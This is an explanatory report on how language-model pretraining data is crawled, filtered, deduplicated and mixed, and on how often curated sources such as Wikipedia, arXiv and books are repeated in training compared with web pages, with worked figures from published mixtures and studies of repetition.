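# Curated Sources in Pretraining Data: Which Published Text Language Models See Most Often

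## How training text is collected, filtered and mixed

A large language model is a program that predicts text. To build one, developers assemble a corpus, a very large body of text, and train the model to predict each token in it from the tokens before. This first and longest phase of training is called pretraining. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released an open English corpus of 2,318 billion words, or 3,059 billion tokens, so a token is about three quarters of a word.

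The open web usually supplies the largest part of a corpus. Much of the rest comes from curated sources, meaning collections whose contents people or rules have selected before any AI developer filters them. Examples include Wikipedia, the preprint server arXiv, published books and licensed news archives. Developers decide how much of each to use, and they may train on one collection several times while leaving much of another unused. How often a text appears in training therefore depends partly on where its author published it.

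It also depends on a long series of processing steps, which are easiest to follow using one page as an example. Suppose someone posts an essay in English on a personal website. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report on the reasoning model of that name, gives page counts for most of the steps such an essay would go through. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives similar counts for a smaller model whose training data anyone can download.

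### Collecting the page

Before the essay can enter a corpus, a crawler must reach it. Crawlers are programs that follow links and download what they find. Microsoft AI runs its own crawler, which obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners state what crawlers may take. The company also uses pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which most open corpora start. According to Soldaini and colleagues, Common Crawl holds over 250 billion pages, gathered in snapshots since 2007. Each snapshot starts again from a list of seed addresses, so the same page can appear in many snapshots. Microsoft AI began with roughly 300 billion Common Crawl pages and had about 100 billion after keeping only the latest copy from each address.

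Its own crawl was larger, at about 1.2 trillion pages, and that number already reflects some choice about which pages to fetch. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI find new pages or rank them for collection. Orr also cites research in which other crawlers favoured older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. If these labs' crawlers do the same, a new personal site with few inbound links is at a disadvantage before anyone assesses its text.

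The crawler downloads HTML, which includes menus and footers as well as the main content. An extraction program tries to keep only the main content. Microsoft AI uses an open tool, Trafilatura, for most pages, but found that off-the-shelf extractors often drop equations and code while keeping the prose around them. For scientific pages, it wrote its own extractor, in which a language model marks each section to be kept or removed but cannot add words. Either method would probably extract a plain essay intact.

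### Unwanted pages and copies

Next, developers remove whole categories of pages. Microsoft AI removes adult and piracy sites, pages that break its content policies and domains on its blocklists. It also scores pages with a detector for AI-generated text and drops domains where manual inspection finds a lot of it. Ettinger and colleagues remove much more at this stage. They discard documents that are too short, too long, repetitive, not in English or contain too many symbols. These filters removed 84.6% of their starting pool.

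The next step is deduplication, which removes identical or nearly identical documents. To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one document per fingerprint. To find near copies, MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap, and Microsoft AI treats a similarity of 0.8 as a match. The company says it removes duplicates because repetition pushes a model towards memorising its training text and learning less elsewhere.

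After deduplication, an essay that fifty websites have copied counts roughly once. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality and that they are discarding it. They do so deliberately, so that they can start from a clean base and then repeat the documents they rate highly.

Developers also have to decide which copy of a duplicated text to keep. Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recently crawled one, but when Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the options on a 2-billion-parameter model in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), keeping the older copy gave higher average benchmark accuracy (60.5 against 58.9). Microsoft AI also ranks all the datasets in its corpus and, when a text appears in several of them, keeps only the copy in the highest-ranked one. So if the essay is also in a collection ranked above the general web, the web copy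 is removed and the essay is sampled at that collection's rate.

| Documents remaining | Microsoft AI, own crawl | Ettinger and colleagues, Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | about 1.2 trillion | 252.6 billion |
| After removal of unwanted pages | 794 billion | 38.8 billion |
| After exact deduplication | 423 billion | 12.8 billion |
| After near-duplicate removal | 189.9 billion, of which 73.4 billion English | 9.8 billion |
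| After quality selection | about 4.6 billion English general pages | 3.15 billion in the final training mix |

### Scoring and sorting

The last row of the table results from quality classifiers, small models that score documents so that developers can decide what to keep or repeat. Microsoft AI first converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Small models then rate the page for qualities such as educational value, factual reliability, writing quality and density of information. Another model combines these ratings, and the company drops the lowest-rated 70% of English general web pages. Rules based on word statistics and punctuation remove more pages.

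About one in sixteen of the 73.4 billion English documents remains in the general web collection after this step. The true survival rate is somewhat higher because pages on science and programming go through separate pipelines. Even so, an original English page seems most likely to be lost at this step. Deduplication removes more documents in total, but it leaves a copy of each text in the corpus.

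"Quality" here means a high score from the scoring model. Many classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles a reference set chosen by the developer, often a curated source. Soldaini and colleagues avoided model-based quality filters for the web part of *Dolma*. They also objected to the term because, they argued, such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". They used cruder rules, such as deleting paragraphs that do not end in punctuation.

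Developers then sort the remaining text into categories. Microsoft AI separates general web pages, science and mathematics, code, and a set of high-value domains. It also builds a collection of long-form prose, and finds candidate sites for it through magazine and reading aggregators and links on social platforms. An essay linked from these sources therefore has a second way to be included. Ettinger and colleagues divide their web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, for a total of 480 bins.

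Developers set a sampling rate for each bin, so a document's bin affects how often it appears in training. The mix in *Olmo 3* gives science, mathematics and software a much larger share than they have on the web. An essay about linear algebra would therefore have a much better chance of being sampled than an equally good one about gardening.

### The mixture and the later phases

A mixture is the set of sources a model trains on and the proportion of training tokens that comes from each. Parmar and colleagues write these proportions as weights that sum to one, so increasing one source's share reduces the share left for the others.

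Developers mostly find good mixture weights by trial. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the answers to a set of test tasks. They fitted a regression to predict performance from the mixture weights, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted result while limiting how often any source could repeat. Microsoft AI did something similar with several thousand larger models. Coding counted for half of its scoring formula, and code made up 54.6% of the final pretraining mixture.

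That result reflects what Microsoft AI wanted from the model more than the quality of the writing. General web text made up 14.9% of the mix, and each token of it was used only about 0.5 times on average. Our imagined essay could therefore pass every filter and still never be used in training.

After pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, Microsoft AI continued with 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, a shorter phase late in pretraining that uses a smaller and more selective mixture. The mixture was 55% code, 35% science and mathematics, and 10% everything else. Ettinger and colleagues used only 100 billion tokens for this phase, 22.5% of them from web pages in a high-quality subset of Common Crawl. A large share of the rest was synthetic text, written by language models, and it included question-and-answer sets built from Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts, so a source can return in mid-training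 in rewritten form.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues train the model first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards success on tasks. Microsoft AI relies mainly on reinforcement learning. Neither method makes much direct use of ordinary web pages.

Retrieval means looking up documents when a user asks a question, as a chatbot with a search tool does. Unlike training, it leaves the model unchanged. *MAI-Thinking-1* has a cut-off of September 2025 for web pages, so an essay posted in October 2025 could reach the model's answers only through retrieval. A chatbot citing an essay is therefore not evidence that the essay was in the training data.

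### Collections that arrive by other routes

Much of this sequence would not have applied if the author had put the same argument into a Wikipedia article, an arXiv paper or a book. Developers usually obtain such collections whole, as database dumps, bulk downloads or purchased archives. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues took Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks from the earlier *Dolma* corpus. The cleaning they describe consists of stripping the markup and dropping entries of 25 words or fewer. They also took arXiv papers from an existing dataset, and code from a set of GitHub repositories that other researchers had filtered for educational value.

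One reason for the separate routes is that web extraction tends to mangle LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, which the arXiv dataset preserves. Microsoft AI trains on Wikipedia's raw markup, which is about three times as long as the cleaned text, because it gave better results and converters lose material such as the fact boxes beside articles. Another reason is that some subjects are scarce on the web. Parmar and colleagues classified the pages in more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found that home pages, news articles and blogs made up over 65%, while finance, law and science were among the rarest subjects. They advise adding academic papers, court records and company filings from elsewhere. A third reason is usage rights. Microsoft AI gets books and journals from various providers, some through direct agreements with publishers, and builds a separate pipeline for each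 one to respect the limits on use.

Curated collections are also filtered. Microsoft AI removes junk files and duplicates from its GitHub code and sorts the rest by quality, and it uses a language model to label every book and journal by topic and usefulness. But filtering seems to remove far less from text that someone has already selected. Ettinger and colleagues crawled 238 million PDF documents, starting from academic sites and paper repositories, and kept 108 million (45%) after cleaning. The corresponding figure for web pages was under 4%. Part of that gap comes from how the documents were counted, because only the web count includes repeated captures of the same page.

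A dump collected separately from the web pages can be out of date. *Olmo 3* appeared in late 2025 with web pages up to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and its arXiv papers stop in April 2023. By contrast, Microsoft AI's books and journals run to March 2026, six months later than its web pages.

### What developers do not disclose

*MAI-Thinking-1* is an unusually detailed report for a commercial model, but Microsoft AI still withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. Most leading developers publish far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure questions, including whether they disclose the five largest sources of each kind of training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data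 was one of the most opaque areas.

New laws have changed this only a little. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of datasets, their size, and whether the developer bought or licensed them (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The topics do not include how heavily a developer samples each source. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and names only broad categories such as "publicly available data". The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified any specific dataset. xAI is challenging the law in a federal appeals court, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could give rivals useful information.

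The European Union asks for more disclosure, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must name their crawlers, list the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, with a lighter rule for small firms. The title of the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* indicates that compliance was incomplete when enforcement began in August 2026. The lab's researchers found some of the summaries, including Google's and Anthropic's, only by accident. A complete domain list would help establish whether a site was scraped, but not how many times a model was trained on its text.

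Nearly all published figures on weighting therefore come from open models and a handful of detailed reports, and it is uncertain how far they apply to the most widely used systems. Microsoft AI kept synthetic text out of pretraining and gave code more than half of the mixture, but other companies may do neither. Open corpora are also not fully independent evidence of commercial practice. Soldaini and colleagues designed *Dolma* to match other developers' recipes as far as those were known, so where it resembles commercial practice, that is partly because it was based on the same limited public information.

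## Sampling weight, share and number of passes

Developers who describe a mixture may report how much text each source holds, what proportion of training it supplied, or how many times the model trained on it. A source can rank high on one measure and low on another. For GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, Common Crawl supplied twenty times as many training tokens as Wikipedia. Yet a Wikipedia article appeared in training, on average, almost eight times as often as a page in the filtered Common Crawl collection.

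### Definitions

A source's sampling weight is the fraction of all training tokens that come from it. Its share of the available text is its fraction of the tokens that the developers hold after filtering and deduplication. The number of passes, which researchers call epochs, is how many times on average each token of the source appears in training:

passes = sampling weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

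GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and 60% of them, or 180 billion, came from Common Crawl. OpenAI had 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text, so training made 0.44 passes over it. Wikipedia had a weight of only 3%, or 9 billion tokens, but the collection held about 3 billion tokens, which gives three passes. OpenAI's figure is 3.4, and rounding can explain the difference. The book collections Books1 and Books2 each had a weight of 8%. Books1 held 12 billion tokens and got 1.9 passes, while Books2 held 55 billion and got 0.43.

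OpenAI sampled each source without replacement until it was used up, then started on that source again. So at 0.44 passes, a page in the collection had a 44% chance of appearing once and no chance of appearing twice. At 3.4 passes, every Wikipedia article appeared three times, and about 40% appeared a fourth time.

Upweighting a source means giving it a sampling weight above its share of the available text. The ratio of the two measures how strong the upweighting is, and it can also be written in terms of passes:

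upweighting factor = sampling weight ÷ share of available text = passes ÷ average passes

The average number of passes is the total training tokens divided by the total available tokens. OpenAI had 499 billion tokens available and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, so the average was 0.6. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens and 3% of the training tokens, so it was upweighted five or six times, depending on which rounded figures one uses. Common Crawl made up 82% of the available tokens and 60% of the training tokens, a factor of about 0.7.

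Because the average number of passes differs between models, repetition alone does not show that a source is upweighted. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 30 sources of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained a model called Comma on them for a trillion tokens. After filtering, they had less than half that much text, so the sources averaged about 2.2 passes. Code got two passes and was therefore slightly downweighted. In GPT-3, nearly the same number of passes gave Books1 a weight more than three times its share.

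Comma also shows that a source repeated several times can have a far lower sampling weight than one used only in part. Patents made up 36% of the filtered text, and although Kandpal and colleagues used only a quarter of them, patents still supplied 4.1% of the training tokens. They repeated the *Public Domain Review*, an online journal with about 1,400 articles in the corpus, six times, and it supplied 0.001%. The model trained on roughly 4,000 times as much patent text, but an article in the journal appeared on average 24 times as often as a patent. An author who wants to know how often one text appears in training needs the number of passes, since sampling weight shows only what kind of text the model mostly trains on.

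### Published mixtures compared

The table below sets GPT-3 and Comma beside four other mixtures:

- Gao, Biderman and colleagues, in *The Pile*, released a corpus of 22 English sources in 2020 with recommended weights.
- MAI-Base-1 (2026) is the base model from which Microsoft AI built MAI-Thinking-1.
- Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe Soofi S, a model funded by the German government. The table covers its first phase, about 20 trillion tokens.
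- Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a small model whose training anyone can check step by step.

The shares of available text follow from the sizes that the developers published.

| Mixture | Source | Share of available text | Sampling weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl, filtered | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| | WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
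| | Books1 | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| | Books2 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| | Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile | Common Crawl, filtered | 27.5% | 18.1% | 1 |
| | GitHub | 11.5% | 7.6% | 1 |
| | Books3 | 12.2% | 12.1% | 1.5 |
| | arXiv | 6.8% | 9.0% | 2 |
| | Stack Exchange | 3.9% | 5.1% | 2 |
| | Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3 |
| Comma | Patents | 36% | 4.1% | 0.25 |
| | Code | 14.1% | 13.0% | 2 |
| | Openly licensed web pages | 3.2% | 8.7% | 6 |
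| | Stack Exchange | 4.9% | 13.5% | 6 |
| | Wikipedia and sister projects | 3.1% | 8.6% | 6 |
| | arXiv papers | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6 |
| MAI-Base-1 | Code | 25% | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| | Science and engineering | 7.5% | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| | Mathematics | 1% | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| | Books and journals | 2% | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| | PDFs | 9% | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| | Web text | 28% | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| | Other languages | 28% | 1.6% | 0.06 |
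| Soofi S, first phase | English web, top tier | 7.3% | 15.5% | about 2.6 |
| | English web, medium tier | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| | Machine-rewritten web pages (one set) | 13% | 9.2% | about 0.9 |
| | English Wikipedia | 0.06% | 0.2% | about 4.3 |
| OPEN-1B | General web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.89 |
| | Educational web pages | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.89 |
| | Code | 12% | 12% | 0.89 |
| | Science and mathematics | 8% | 8% | 0.89 |

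General web text gets fewer passes than the average source in GPT-3, the Pile and MAI-Base-1. Wikipedia gets three times as many passes as web text in the Pile and nearly eight times as many in GPT-3. In MAI-Base-1, mathematics gets almost ten times as many passes as web text.

The other mixtures fit this pattern less well. Kandpal and colleagues capped each source in Comma at six passes, and 19 of the 30 sources reached the cap. These include arXiv and Stack Exchange, but also a recipe site and the chat logs of the Ubuntu software project. They also include an unusual selection of web pages, drawn from 537 domains whose open licences the team had checked by hand. Similar collections could get very different numbers of passes. One large set of open-access research papers got six, while papers from the medical archive PubMed Central got one.

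Droste and colleagues divided web text into tiers by quality score. They planned three passes over the top tier and left out the medium tier, which held 4.3 trillion tokens. The source they repeated most in the first phase was German web pages in the top tenth for educational quality, at a planned 8.4 passes. So a general web page can get more passes than a Wikipedia article if it scores well enough and good text in its language is scarce.

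Donaghy and colleagues weighted OPEN-1B's four sources in proportion to their size, so none was upweighted and each got 0.89 passes. But they relied on datasets that other researchers had already filtered, and then kept only about a quarter of the educational web pages, so texts may still have had very unequal chances of getting into the corpus.

### Limits of the comparison

These figures are less exact than the decimals suggest. OpenAI's numbers for WebText2 are inconsistent. A 22% weight on 19 billion tokens gives 3.5 passes, but the published figure is 2.9, and rounding cannot explain the difference. Gao and colleagues give weights as percentages of bytes, and the token counts for Comma are the size in bytes divided by four. Both methods probably understate the share of tokens from code and formulas, which usually break into more tokens per byte than prose does.

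The categories also differ. Microsoft AI sorts web pages partly by subject, so its figure of 5.28 passes for mathematics covers some ordinary websites. That figure is an average over several datasets, each of which could repeat up to eight times. The company gives no separate figures for Wikipedia or arXiv. The number of passes over Wikipedia would depend on the format as well as the weight. At a fixed weight, using the longer raw markup instead of cleaned text cuts the number of passes to a third.

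The number of passes also depends on the length of the training run. The table's figures for the Pile assume one full pass through the weighted corpus, which is roughly 395 billion tokens at the rate of about 0.29 tokens per byte that Gao and colleagues measured. A model trained on the Pile for 300 billion tokens would go through Wikipedia about 2.3 times, rather than the three times listed in the table. The table's figures for Soofi S are the planned passes scaled down, because the first phase used about 20 trillion of the planned 23 trillion tokens.

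Later training phases add more passes. Kandpal and colleagues ended Comma's training with a short phase on selected sources, which made two more passes over open textbooks and other small collections, bringing them to about eight in total. They also trained a second model for two trillion tokens by going through everything roughly twice, which brought the most repeated sources to 16 passes. For Soofi S, a second phase raises English Wikipedia from about 4.3 passes to 6.4.

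The same calculation for MAI-Base-1 shows the gap widening late in training. Mid-training added, on average, about half a pass over the science and mathematics text, but only about 0.02 passes over everything outside science, mathematics and code. The mid-training mixture was selective, so individual documents would have gained either more than these averages or nothing.

### Expected exposures

Passes describe only the text that made it into a corpus. To estimate how often a model will train on a text that someone has just published, one also needs the inclusion probability, the chance that the text gets into the corpus:

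expected exposures = inclusion probability × passes

Texts from a single source can get the same number of passes but differ in how likely they are to be included. Kandpal and colleagues could use the abstract of every arXiv paper, but the full text only of papers under an open licence. After filtering, they had 2.5 million abstracts and about 304,000 full papers, and both collections got six passes. A randomly chosen arXiv paper therefore had about 5.9 expected exposures for its abstract and about 0.7 for its full text, because the full-text collection included only 12% of papers.

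If we count only passes through the data, an article in Wikipedia would get 3.4 exposures during GPT-3's training, compared with 0.44 for the same article on an ordinary web page, a ratio of 7.7.

This assumes that the web page survives filtering. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3%. If the page had a 1.3% chance of being kept, its expected exposures fall to 0.013 × 0.44, or about 0.006. Wikipedia's remain at 3.4, assuming that OpenAI used the whole encyclopedia. The ratio of Wikipedia's expected exposures to the page's is then about 600.

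The 1.3% is a fraction of bytes. The fraction of pages kept could be quite different, because long pages count for more than short ones and the raw total covers 41 monthly crawls, which may contain the same page several times. OpenAI describes the 45 terabytes as compressed text. The 570 gigabytes is probably compressed too, since it corresponds to 400 billion tokens, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes as plain text at the rate Gao and colleagues measured.

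A more serious problem is that 1.3% describes the average crawled text, much of which is nothing like an encyclopedia article. OpenAI scored each page from 0 to 1 with a classifier that used Wikipedia, books and WebText as examples of good text. It then kept the page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution exceeded one minus the score. With the setting OpenAI chose, the chance of keeping a page works out at (2 − score)⁻⁹, which falls very steeply:

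| Classifier score | Chance of being kept | Expected exposures on the web | Wikipedia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.44 | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 42% | 0.19 | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.011 | 300 times |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.0009 | 4,000 times |

The classifier was trained on Wikipedia, so a web article written in Wikipedia's style would probably have scored near the top. For the same text in both places, a Wikipedia advantage of about 8 to 20 times therefore seems more realistic than 600 times, which is the ratio between a Wikipedia article and typical web text.

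These figures assume that the article is already in Wikipedia. An author deciding where to publish would also have to multiply the article's expected exposures by the chance that Wikipedia's editors keep it. If they kept one such article in ten, its expected exposures would be 0.34, below the 0.44 of a web page certain to pass the filter. Expected exposures also count only how often a text appears in training, not how much each appearance changes the model.

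### When a text is in two sources

Many texts appear in more than one source. If the developers keep both copies, their expected exposures add up. Donaghy and colleagues report that no document appears twice in the training of OPEN-1B, but they did not remove the overlap between their two web collections. A page that is in both has 1.78 expected exposures (0.89 + 0.89). This in effect upweights pages that passed both sets of filters, although no source is itself upweighted.

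OpenAI removed one such overlap from GPT-3's data by deleting WebText pages from Common Crawl. A page in both collections therefore got only the 2.9 passes from WebText2, without the additional 0.44 from Common Crawl. Otherwise, OpenAI looked for duplicates only within each dataset, so a copy of a Wikipedia article on another website could have stayed in the Common Crawl collection and added up to 0.44 exposures to the original's 3.4.

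Microsoft AI used to handle known overlaps one at a time, for example by excluding Wikipedia's domain from its web crawls. As it added more sources, it replaced these exclusions with its dataset ranking, keeping only the copy from the highest-ranked dataset. The rule also covers semantic duplicates, documents that are worded differently but have very similar content, so a light rewrite may count as a copy.

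Under this rule, a text that is in two datasets gets only the passes of the higher-ranked one. For example, if the family averages applied to a text in both the books and journals family (1.65 passes) and the PDF family (0.53), keeping both copies would give it 2.18 passes. The ranking rule gives it 1.65 if the books dataset ranks higher and 0.53 if the PDF dataset does. Microsoft AI has not published the ranking, and its description does not require higher-ranked datasets to have more passes, so a second copy could reduce how often a text appears.

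A second copy still has some value, because it gives the text another chance of being included. If source A ranks above source B, and the two chances of inclusion are independent, then:

expected exposures = (chance in A × passes in A) + (chance not in A × chance in B × passes in B)

Suppose a text has a one-in-five chance of entering the books family and an even chance of entering web text, which gets 0.55 passes. Its expected exposures are about 0.28 if it is published only on the web, and 0.55 if it is published in both places (0.33 from books plus 0.22 from web text). Adding the second venue doubles the figure in this example, mostly because the books family gets three times as many passes.

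The ranking also affects the mixture table. Microsoft AI warns that changing one dataset can move text from one source to another without adding any new text. A high-ranked dataset takes the text it shares with others, which makes it larger. At a fixed sampling weight, a larger source gets fewer passes.

These rules compare whole documents, so they leave most quotations in place. Kandpal and colleagues removed a document only if it shared more than 90% of its 20-word sequences with another. A page that quotes half of a Wikipedia article and adds commentary would stay in the corpus, and the quoted passage would appear in training at Wikipedia's rate and again at the rate of the page's source.

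## Why developers repeat some sources and when repetition stops helping

Each extra pass over a source replaces other text the model could have trained on. OpenAI repeated Wikipedia while training GPT-3 and left over half of its filtered Common Crawl text unused. Whether that was a good choice depends on how much more useful a token of curated text is than a token of web text, and on how quickly the curated text becomes less useful when repeated.

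### The case for upweighting

Developers usually argue that a model should learn more from the same amount of training on curated text, because an encyclopedia article or a research paper seems to hold more information per token than a typical web page. They also point to benchmark results, where models trained on carefully weighted mixtures do better than models trained on mixtures that sample each source in proportion to its size.

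Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for the second point in *Olmix*, which describes and tests the method behind the Olmo 3 mixture. They divided about 6.3 trillion tokens into 64 groups: 24 web topics, 21 topics of PDF documents, 15 programming languages and four single sources, including Wikipedia and arXiv. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and measured how well the models predicted correct answers on 52 tasks. A model trained on the best mixture needed a third as many steps to match the final score of a model trained on every group in proportion to its size.

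About half of those tasks were mathematics or programming, which favours sources on those subjects. The result is also better evidence about proportions than about repetition. Chen and colleagues chose their mixtures for a run of one trillion tokens, with at most four passes over any group, but the test models trained on only a tenth as many tokens. If these models drew on the full collections, even a group at the limit would have had only about 0.4 passes.

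The benefit also depends on what the developer tests. Microsoft AI compared many mixtures on graduate-level physics problems. Models did better with more PDFs and more web pages on science and mathematics, while general web text made little difference. Extra code did not seem to help, even though code made up most of the final mixture.

### What a repeated token is worth

The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of a cleaned web corpus called C4. Some models trained once on a large subset, and others trained many times on a small one. From the results they fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated collection is worth:

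effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four passes means R = 3. R\* is a constant that sets how slowly the value of repetition declines, and its value in the experiments was about 15. When R is small, the formula gives nearly the same result as counting every pass in full, but each new pass adds less as R grows.

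For a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is roughly the size of the Wikipedia copy in *Olmix*, the formula gives these values:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 40 billion | 37 billion | 85% |
| 8 | 80 billion | 66 billion | 65% |
| 16 | 160 billion | 105 billion | 38% |
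| 40 | 400 billion | 149 billion | 8% |

No number of passes could make the collection worth more than 160 billion fresh tokens.

The first few repetitions do very little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss (its error in predicting unseen text) only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion. Scores on language tasks did not fall significantly until after about four passes. The common rule of thumb that four passes are safe comes from these results.

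But the formula compares repeated text with fresh text of the same kind, while a developer deciding whether to repeat Wikipedia is comparing it with fresh web text, which may be worth less to begin with. Suppose a token of curated text is worth 1.2 tokens of web text on the first pass. At the formula's rate of decline, repeating the curated text is then better than using fresh web text up to about the fourth pass. If a curated token is worth 1.5 web tokens, the limit is about the seventh pass, and if it is worth two, about the eleventh. So even a modest quality advantage can justify a fair amount of repetition, though nobody has a reliable general figure for that advantage.

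Repetition sometimes makes real models worse, which the formula also leaves out, because it lets the value of a pass fall towards zero but never below it. In runs of 44 passes, the loss began to rise midway through training and ended well above what the formula predicted. Muennighoff and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly damaged the model. Developers usually repeat only part of a corpus, so that experiment is closer to upweighting than those of Muennighoff and colleagues, who repeated the whole corpus.

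### Repetition inside a mixture

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied the more realistic case of mixing a small target collection, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers or German web text, with enough general web text that none of it repeated. Over more than 2,000 training runs, they varied the size of the target collection, its sampling weight and the size of the model.

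They found that a model could use a scarce collection 15 to 20 times before its loss on that kind of text stopped improving, far more than the rule of thumb allows. Their explanation is that the fresh web text keeps the model from overfitting, which means learning the details of its training text at the expense of anything more general. Their formula has the same declining curve for the repeated part, but adds the fresh part at full value:

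effective data = fresh general tokens + τ × effective target tokens

The constant τ measures the value of a target token relative to a general one. The full loss formula also includes a penalty that grows with the target's sampling weight.

When models began to overfit depended on the number of passes over the collection, regardless of the weight and collection size that produced it. With 50 million tokens of German, for example, the best weight was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million. The larger model trained for about five times as long, so both weights come to roughly 20 passes. A sampling weight that works well in one run can therefore be harmful in a longer one.

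Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show how easily a short training run can mislead developers choosing a mixture for a longer one. They mixed a collection of highly rated Wikipedia articles, about 117 million tokens, with general web text. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in a run of 232 million tokens was all Wikipedia, or about two passes through the articles. In a run sixteen times as long, the best mixture was only 15% Wikipedia, or about five passes. Using the short run's mixture in the long run would have repeated the articles 32 times.

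Their remedy is to shrink the collections in proportion to the test run. If the test run uses a sixteenth of the tokens, it should use a sixteenth of the Wikipedia articles, so that each article repeats as often as it would in the full run. For the largest model, one such test gave a mixture within 10 percentage points of the best one, while the ordinary short test was off by 85 points. The remedy failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, apparently because the reduced collection left it too little text to learn from.

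The two studies seem to disagree about how much repetition is best. *Repetition Mismatch* found that about five passes worked best for its two largest models, while Sedova and colleagues found that 15 to 20 did. Much of the difference probably comes from how long the models trained relative to their size. The largest model in *Repetition Mismatch* trained on about three tokens per parameter, while Sedova and colleagues used around 100. When the 30-million-parameter model in *Repetition Mismatch* trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, its best number of passes was about 24.

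Neither study used a model with much more than a billion parameters. Both measured success mainly by how well the model predicted more text from the target source. Repeating Wikipedia 20 times may work best for predicting unseen Wikipedia articles, but it may not be the best way to build an assistant.

### When web text does better

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) looks for good weights for the Pile's sources without choosing any tasks in advance. The method trains a small reference model on the original mixture, then trains a second small model and compares the two models' losses on every source at each step. It raises the weight of the sources where the second model's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. The aim is to concentrate on text the model could still learn from, rather than text that is already easy or close to unpredictable. The average weights over this second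 run then become the mixture for a much larger model.

The learned mixture moved heavily towards general web pages:

| Source in the Pile | Original weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
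| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| arXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| PhilPapers | 0.3% | 2.7% |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new weights scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average across five tests of question answering and word prediction than one trained on the old mixture, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose weights had fallen. It improved on arXiv papers despite training on far fewer of them, presumably because some of what it learned from web pages carried over.

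This is good evidence that curated sources don't always deserve more weight, but it doesn't support any exact mixture. When Xie and colleagues used a larger, one-billion-parameter model to set the weights, the result favoured OpenWebText2 over Common Crawl. That mixture still beat the original, but by much less than the mixture set using the smaller model. None of the five tests involved programming or advanced mathematics, where code and papers would be most likely to help.

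The result for Wikipedia is also less clear than it looks in the table. The table gives its original weight as 9.2%, about six times the 1.5% that Gao and colleagues published. Xie and colleagues counted tokens rather than bytes, and they note that counts vary with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. But these differences in counting seem unlikely to explain such a large gap by themselves. Even after the cut, Wikipedia's weight was several times what Gao and colleagues had recommended.

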